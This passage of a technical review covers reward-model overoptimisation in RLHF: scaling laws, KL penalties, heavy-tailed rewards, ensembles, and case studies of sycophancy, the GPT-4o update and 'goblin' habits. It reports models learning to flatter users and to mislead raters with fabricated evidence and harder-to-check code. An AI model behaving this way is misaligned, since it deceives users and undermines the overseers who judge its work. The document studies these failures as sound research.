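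More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, though a and b didn't change with data as neatly as with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons again didn't help. A proxy that saw 2,000 comparisons once had a validation loss of 0.686, and four passes over them brought it only to 0.684. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

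Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. Later results suggest that validation scores are a less reliable guide to robustness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes experiments with generative reward models, which write text before giving a verdict. Models that reasoned first beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once policies were trained against the reward models.

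Policy size appeared to have little effect on overoptimisation when the team compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. With only two sizes, this evidence is suggestive at best, and the team warns that their laws may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

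PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, and it began to overoptimise at a much larger KL. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although PPO eventually reached a higher peak gold score. KL measures every change to the policy, including changes that affect neither reward, so a divergence of 10 nats may be far past the gold peak for one method and well short of it for another.

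The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh comparisons would help. If the team retrains the reward model k times during the run, and a and b stay the same each time, the final gold reward rises by b·d·log k. In the illustrative case, splitting the run into two equal parts would add 1.24 at the old peak. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it. In an experiment summarised by Wang and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each further round helped less.

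### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran nearly all their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same. The penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping early would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two rewards.

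On this evidence, β determines where on the curve a run ends but does not improve the curve. A run with a well-chosen β would produce a policy as good as one from a run without a penalty that was stopped at the right moment. The team cautioned that the result might depend heavily on other training settings.

They also noticed that PPO's clipping, which limits each update, slowed the drift, apparently with less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty caused. They could not say why. Clipping isn't a dependable substitute for the penalty, though. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports runs that replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied outputs. In these runs, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model kept drifting and eventually overoptimised even with a clipping range of 0.0001, compared with a common setting of 0.2. Drift stayed bounded in runs with a KL constraint.

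Both a penalty and early stopping still require finding the peak. In practice, this means collecting new human ratings at several checkpoints, an expense that using a simulated rater avoided.

### The same curve in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β each. Win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose with KL and then fell. When the KL constraint was loose, most runs did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

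The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate more strongly than they support the logarithmic term.

Part of the cause is that the comparisons leave the policy underdetermined. Suppose two raters disagree about which of two responses to a prompt is better. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of those two responses. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the loss, but so does one that puts nearly all of it on a third response nobody has rated. Model size also mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it. This is unsurprising,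 because in DPO the same network is both the policy and an implicit reward model.

### How much drift the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best KL depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an answer from a much simplified version of the problem.

They imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The trained policy uses the results to pick a suitable response, but may diverge by at most K nats from a reference policy that ignores reward. Its average gain over the reference policy, Δ, then obeys

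$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments, one about drift and one about data.

The argument about drift starts from the reference policy. It picks responses without regard to reward, so its reward follows a normal distribution around μ (ignoring prompts with no suitable answer, which only help the bound). A standard inequality limits how far any average can move when one distribution replaces another. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. Aouad and colleagues set f to t times the reward's excess over μ, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

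$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is true for every t, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Substituting it yields Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

In the argument about data, the policy has no KL limit and makes perfect use of the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking one outside this set earns μ on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best of them. The largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, which is where the logarithm comes from. Optimising over t as before, with log(1+2pM) in place of K, completes the proof. The added 1 covers prompts for which no compared response is both suitable and better than average.

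Suppose σ = 1, p = 1% and M = 100,000. Then about 2,000 of the compared responses suit a given prompt, and log 2,001 is 7.6. With a budget of 2 nats, the gain is at most 2 standard deviations, and more data can't raise this limit. With a budget of 20 nats, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations, the same as with 7.6 nats, and ten times as much data would raise it only to 4.5.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can get close to the bound. Their construction uses the M comparisons to cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks those responses completely. With enough data and a large enough budget, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound. The result also holds for noisy labels, although the policy may need more comparisons.

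They conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3 nats. A smaller budget leaves some of the annotators' information unused, while a larger one adds drift that cannot bring further gains and risks overoptimisation.

This bound is more useful for showing how quantities scale than for choosing an exact setting, because p can't be measured directly from a dataset. p represents how far comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain on new prompts whose responses never appeared in the training data. Real reward models generalise from features of the text, so the theory's "responses" are better understood as recurring kinds of answer. The bound also levels off where Gao's curves fall, because it assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate given the labels, and optimising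 such an estimate harder does no harm on average. The bound therefore shows when gains must stop, but not how much harm a flawed proxy will do afterwards.

The team tested the formula by repeating the simulated-rater design with newer models. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data grew from 600 comparisons to 300,000. For each proxy, the team drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

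For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%, so the returns to data clearly diminish fast. The square root is harder to establish, because √(log M) and log M are almost linear functions of each other over this range. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same proxy, and slightly more than √(log M) when the team made the labels noisy. Statistical tests on the larger proxies did favour √(log M). The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but the curve still fit well when they were not exactly normal.

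The experiments tested best-of-n and policy tilting, but not PPO. Policy tilting reweights a fixed set of sampled responses by exp(score/β), which approximates the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Both methods can only choose among responses that the reference policy has written, whereas PPO can move step by step to text that the reference policy would almost never produce, such as the nonsense that fooled the 2019 classifier. PPO also uses KL less efficiently, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n may be too tight for PPO. Because the team fitted the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurred, the advice on K rests mainly on the theory.

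### When a KL penalty cannot help

Aouad's argument about drift works because high rewards are very rare under a normal distribution, so moving probability towards them greatly increases the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the probability of large proxy errors falls more slowly than under a normal distribution.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Stock-market returns are an example. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

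In their construction, q is the reference model's probability of scoring above a threshold t. The new policy behaves like the reference model, except that it scores above t with probability c/t. Since these scores are all larger than t, they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence from the reference model is roughly (c/t) × log(1/q). For a normal distribution, log(1/q) grows like t²/2, so the divergence rises with t, and rare, very high scores are an inefficient way to raise the average. If the tail falls off as a power, say q = 1/t³, then log(1/q) is only 3 log t, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

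With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the reference model exceeds the threshold once in a billion responses and the new policy once in a hundred. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.15 nats, but its average proxy reward is higher by at least 10. With t = 1,000,000, the new policy can achieve at least the same gain by exceeding the threshold only once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

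Such a policy is no better than the reference model in true quality, because nearly all its responses are the same as the reference model's and its rare, very high rewards come from errors in the proxy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Changing β does not prevent it. The formula for the optimal policy divides by Z(x), the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference model. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite at every positive β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

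The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that PPO will find them. A training run can only reinforce responses it samples, and it may never sample a one-in-a-billion response. Kwa and colleagues thought an ordinary penalised run would more likely let both reward and KL grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They were more worried about runs that hold KL at a fixed target, as the 2019 summarisation runs did. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way may gain more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

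They then checked two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Pythia's scores for random strings of tokens looked close to normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also used a search algorithm to look for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and Llama would almost never have produced it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, while its KL divergence from Llama would be more than 13 nats. No search can cover all possible sequences, but the team found none with rewards near the very large ones in the theorem.

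A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), supports this. It describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on, and its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially. Other kinds of reward, such as trading profit, could still be heavy-tailed.

Light-tailed error makes a KL penalty effective only if the error is also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that under these two conditions, lowering β raises true quality without limit, provided quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound. Overoptimisation would then never occur. Gao and colleagues did observe it, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

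They give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Moderate selection on the proxy improves quality, but stronger selection undoes the improvement. At extremely high proxy scores, excellent responses are rarer than mediocre ones with a large positive error, so the selected responses become increasingly mediocre. This happens even though none of the distributions is heavy-tailed, and KL does not help distinguish the overrated responses from the good ones.

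Capping the reward directly addresses heavy tails. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to a reference answer, which always lies between 0 and 1. A cap removes extreme rewards but leaves ordinary exploits in place. At a β of 0.04, the probability of a response that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, is still multiplied by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Capping also discards information when the large values are real, as they would be for an agent that trades shares.

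A KL penalty can preserve hacking when the reference model already hacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied training with verifiable rewards in which the checker accepted some exploits along with correct answers. In one setting, training without a penalty made exploits rarer among accepted answers than they were for the base model. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model's mixture of correct answers and exploits.

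## Answers that win approval without being right

Experiments with a gold model cannot detect mistakes in the human judgements behind it. A reward model learns these mistakes too, as happened when raters approved copied summaries. The best-studied mistake is a preference for agreement. Researchers call model behaviour sycophancy when it wins people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake.

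### How often flattery beats a correct answer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all developed with human feedback. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were really not sure.

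"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examines whether human feedback encourages models to agree with users, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training reward models. GPT-4 described each pair of responses in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which was closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the rater's choice correctly for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

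Six points is a small effect, but PPO can magnify it, much as it does a slight preference for length. By the same calculation, if raters chose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses 56% of the time, the optimal policy at a β of 0.04 would multiply that response's relative probability by about 400. An agreeable falsehood scores higher than a less agreeable truth only if agreement raises the reward more than the error lowers it. When raters can't spot the error, it barely lowers the reward.

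Sharma's team tested this with 266 misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The possible responses were a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher 45% of the time.

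The test was deliberately tough, as the team had picked each agreeing text as the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidates, which is 7.3 nats of optimisation by the best-of-n formula. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for longer, more detailed answers. The 45% is better evidence because both texts included explanations. Neither figure measures how often ordinary training produces such polished falsehoods.

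Five crowd workers, without internet access, compared each text that agreed with a misconception against a correction that explained the error. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging someone else's mistake, and a user who holds the mistaken belief may well find the agreeing text even more attractive.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 candidates made a model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but Claude 2 became more likely to repeat them during reinforcement learning. Its feedback also became more likely to follow users' stated tastes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

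The reward model's weakness was clearest when the team sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic. An ideal judge, which always picks a truthful response if there is one, still picked a sycophantic response for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model did so for about 75%. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model ranked a sycophantic response above an available truthful one.

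In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages to find the stage at which such behaviour appears. The checkpoints ranged from base models through SFT and preference optimisation to release. The base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint showed this behaviour. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This suggests that the habit comes from post-training, but post-training includes SFT, so the result does not show that learned rewards alone are responsible.

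### Wrong answers that are harder to fault

Agreement can win approval only when the user has revealed an opinion. On other tasks, a policy can win approval by making its errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every official test (34 on average). Each policy was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT and then PPO.

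The team ran the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of question, the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the responses of two models. For the programming task, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the team wrote a rule that imitated raters. Raters in a pilot had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest official tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the raters, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, but only 0.49 with actual correctness.

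Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to evaluate answers, giving them three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to evaluate each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after PPO, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

PPO barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it changed the raters' verdicts a good deal:

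| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after PPO | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after PPO | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after PPO, so a change in the difficulty of the failed questions can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, raters made errors on 58.5% of questions, more than if they had flipped a coin. They were already struggling before PPO, which is unsurprising given that the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read one.

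Less effort from the raters doesn't explain the errors either. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after PPO. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer after PPO (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters made more errors after PPO (between 71% and 90%, depending on the task and reward). As a control, the team trained policies on actual correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

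Before PPO, wrong arguments were often easy to spot because they were inconsistent, for instance defending answer A at the start and answer B at the end. After PPO, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. One policy supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the program written after PPO passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easier to catch because it was in a clearly separated function.

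### A dispute over the training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Fluri, Chandna and Carroll for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes problems they found in the paper's code when they tried to build on it. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy was given only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it to fit a limit of 482 tokens. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it classified about 86–88% as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. When they ran the original code, the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

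Under these conditions the policy usually can't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main thing left to improve is how convincing the argument sounds. Fluri and his co-authors regard the missing text as a bug, and object in particular to the original paper's claim to have studied a standard RLHF pipeline.

They then retrained the reading policy with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

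In a further run, Fluri, Chandna and Carroll shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell during training, so they report that reward hacking had disappeared. They count a run as hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. On a broader definition, a policy that gains reward while its answers stay near chance may still be hacking. The text was still missing in this run, which undercuts their statement that the hacking was entirely due to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must have made some difference. They didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain on the other two set-ups, partly because each run needed eight large graphics processors for about three days.

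*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. They added that popular training software often truncates text and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. In their view, the flawed reward was part of the design, but they had not intended the model to mislead human raters. A reader answered that the original paper had presented its training as natural and that other researchers had cited it on that understanding.

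The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Raters often do judge answers without checking the source, but shortening the text the policy reads only makes correct answers harder to give and doesn't imitate any human limitation. The reading results therefore show what PPO does when persuasion is almost the only way to gain reward, but we can't infer from them how often RLHF creates that situation.

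The programming result has held up better so far. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. Even so, the critics wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

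### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

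OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May and described the training. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

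A small calculation shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus w times the thumbs score, and a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary score but 0.5 higher on the thumbs score. The honest reply leads by 0.05 points at w = 0.5 and trails by 0.05 at w = 0.7. With a β of 0.04, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of flattery relative to honesty by 0.29 at the lower weight and by 3.5 at the higher one. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.7 is therefore enough to make training reinforce flattery instead of suppressing it.

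These numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights. It also did not describe the training algorithm in detail, explain how it turned clicks into a reward, or report a comparison run without the thumbs signal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it used PPO, or how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary on the site DeepLearning.AI, says that the company attributed the problem to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI was more cautious, saying that each of the changes may have played a part and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Its two accounts also leave the history of the signal unclear. In the first, OpenAI describes using thumbs data as normal practice, but in the second it says that the April update introduced an additional reward based on that data.

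Before launch, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality. OpenAI then gave it to a small share of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

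The A/B test could not provide an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model to score well on the clicks. A policy that pleases people in the moment should pass such a test. Users may also favour agreement more than hired raters do, because they are often judging responses to their own ideas or plans.

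By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

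### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the best-documented disclosure of this kind from 2026, though it concerns a much less serious habit. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, concentrated in a user-selectable personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

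To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't say whether this signal came from a trained reward model or from a language model with written instructions. Sycophancy is harder to audit this way, because a program can't recognise undeserved agreement as easily as it can count a word.

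OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt, and the company concluded that the habit had probably transferred. Training on the model's outputs could then spread it further. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* treats this feedback loop as the established cause of the spread. OpenAI showed that the words were in the data, but it didn't report a training run without them.

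If a habit enters the SFT data, the next reference model may have it from the start, and a KL penalty would help preserve it. Removing the faulty reward is then no longer enough to eliminate the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

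## Repairing the reward and counting what remains

OpenAI could filter out the goblins because someone had noticed them. Other repairs are meant to make a reward harder to exploit before anyone knows what the exploit will look like. Researchers have tried scoring each answer with several reward models, limiting how much a high score counts, penalising changes inside the policy's network, and retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

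### Ensembles: mean, minimum and variance penalty

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can agree about ordinary answers and still disagree about the odd ones that a policy produces late in PPO. A high score from only one of several models is therefore a warning sign. An ensemble makes use of this. It scores every answer with k reward models and combines the scores, $r_1$ to $r_k$, into one reward. Three common rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty on the variance:

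$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad\qquad \min_i r_i \qquad\qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The weight λ sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose three reward models give an exploit scores of 9, 1 and 2, and each gives an honest answer a 3. A policy trained on the first model alone would gain six points by switching to the exploit. If the policy is trained on the mean score instead, the exploit gets 4 and still wins by one point. If it is trained on the minimum, the exploit gets 1 and loses by two. The third option is to subtract λ times the variance, which is about 12.7 for the exploit and zero for the honest answer, from the mean. At λ = 0.1 the exploit gets 2.7 and narrowly loses, but at λ = 0.01 it gets 3.9 and wins again.

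Now suppose all three models score a padded answer 4 and a better, shorter one 3. Every rule ranks the padded answer first, and changing λ makes no difference because the variance is zero for both answers. The ensemble misses this error because it detects only disagreement between the models.

Adding reward models to an ensemble does not reduce the error they share. Each model's error has a part common to all members, with variance s², and a part of its own, with variance v². The mean of k members therefore has an error variance of s² + v²/k. If s² and v² are both 0.5, using five members instead of one reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, but adding more cannot bring it below 0.5.

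The cautious rules can also underrate good answers. If one model wrongly gives an excellent answer 1 while the other two give it 6, taking the minimum ranks that answer below a mediocre one that all three models score 3.

### What ensembles caught and what they missed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in the simulated set-up of Gao and colleagues, where a large gold model stands in for human raters. They ran the tests with clean labels and with 25% label noise. In best-of-n sampling, with n as high as 12,500, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, while the mean overoptimised on the noisy labels. They reported that these two cautious rules improved best-of-n results by up to 70%. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.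 They found that this combination did not reduce performance.

The set-up favours ensembles. The gold model both labels the data and defines quality, so the labels contain no systematic mistake for all the members to learn. The added noise lacked hurried raters' consistent bias towards one kind of answer, so it was a weaker test.

Experiments with human preference data gave a less hopeful result. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times per task, again with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarising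 Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising documents without factual errors.

The team had to make the models' scores comparable before combining them. The pairwise loss constrains only the difference between two answers' scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt ten points higher than another. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model, regardless of the answers' quality. The team added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

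The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but would steer a policy differently. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. Yet on both the Reddit and the assistant task, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

Reward models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less, which made them less useful in an ensemble. When one model picked the best of n answers, others from its pretraining run also overrated its choices, while models from other runs gave those choices clearly lower scores. Fine-tuning starts from the features that the pretrained network computes, so models with the same start probably overrate the same text. An ensemble of five separately pretrained models did better than an ensemble of five that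 shared a pretraining run. With the largest reward models and scores averaged across the ensemble, the Reddit summaries it selected beat the SFT model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for an average single model.

Under PPO, the gold reward, which came from a larger T5 reward model, fell most often for policies trained on a single reward model and least often for those trained on ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. With these ensembles, it fell only when the members were of the smallest size. However, the larger T5 model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. A second evaluation with Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, found more hacking. Experiments whose gold reward and proxy come from the same data may therefore understate hacking.

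Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' answers and found five habits that even the separately pretrained ensembles had not prevented. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. GPT-2 had also learned to copy in 2019. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because leaving numbers out avoids getting them wrong. The fifth habit was answering in lists. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. After PPO, lists made up roughly half of the answers from the ensemble's policy and from the policies of three of its five members.

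The lists are the most puzzling of these because raters had shown no liking for them, so biased labels can't be the whole explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's disagreement is informative for answers near the line between good and bad, but too small for answers far from the training data. There, the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Separate pretraining makes this less likely, but all five T5 models were pretrained on samples of the same web text and then trained on the same comparisons.

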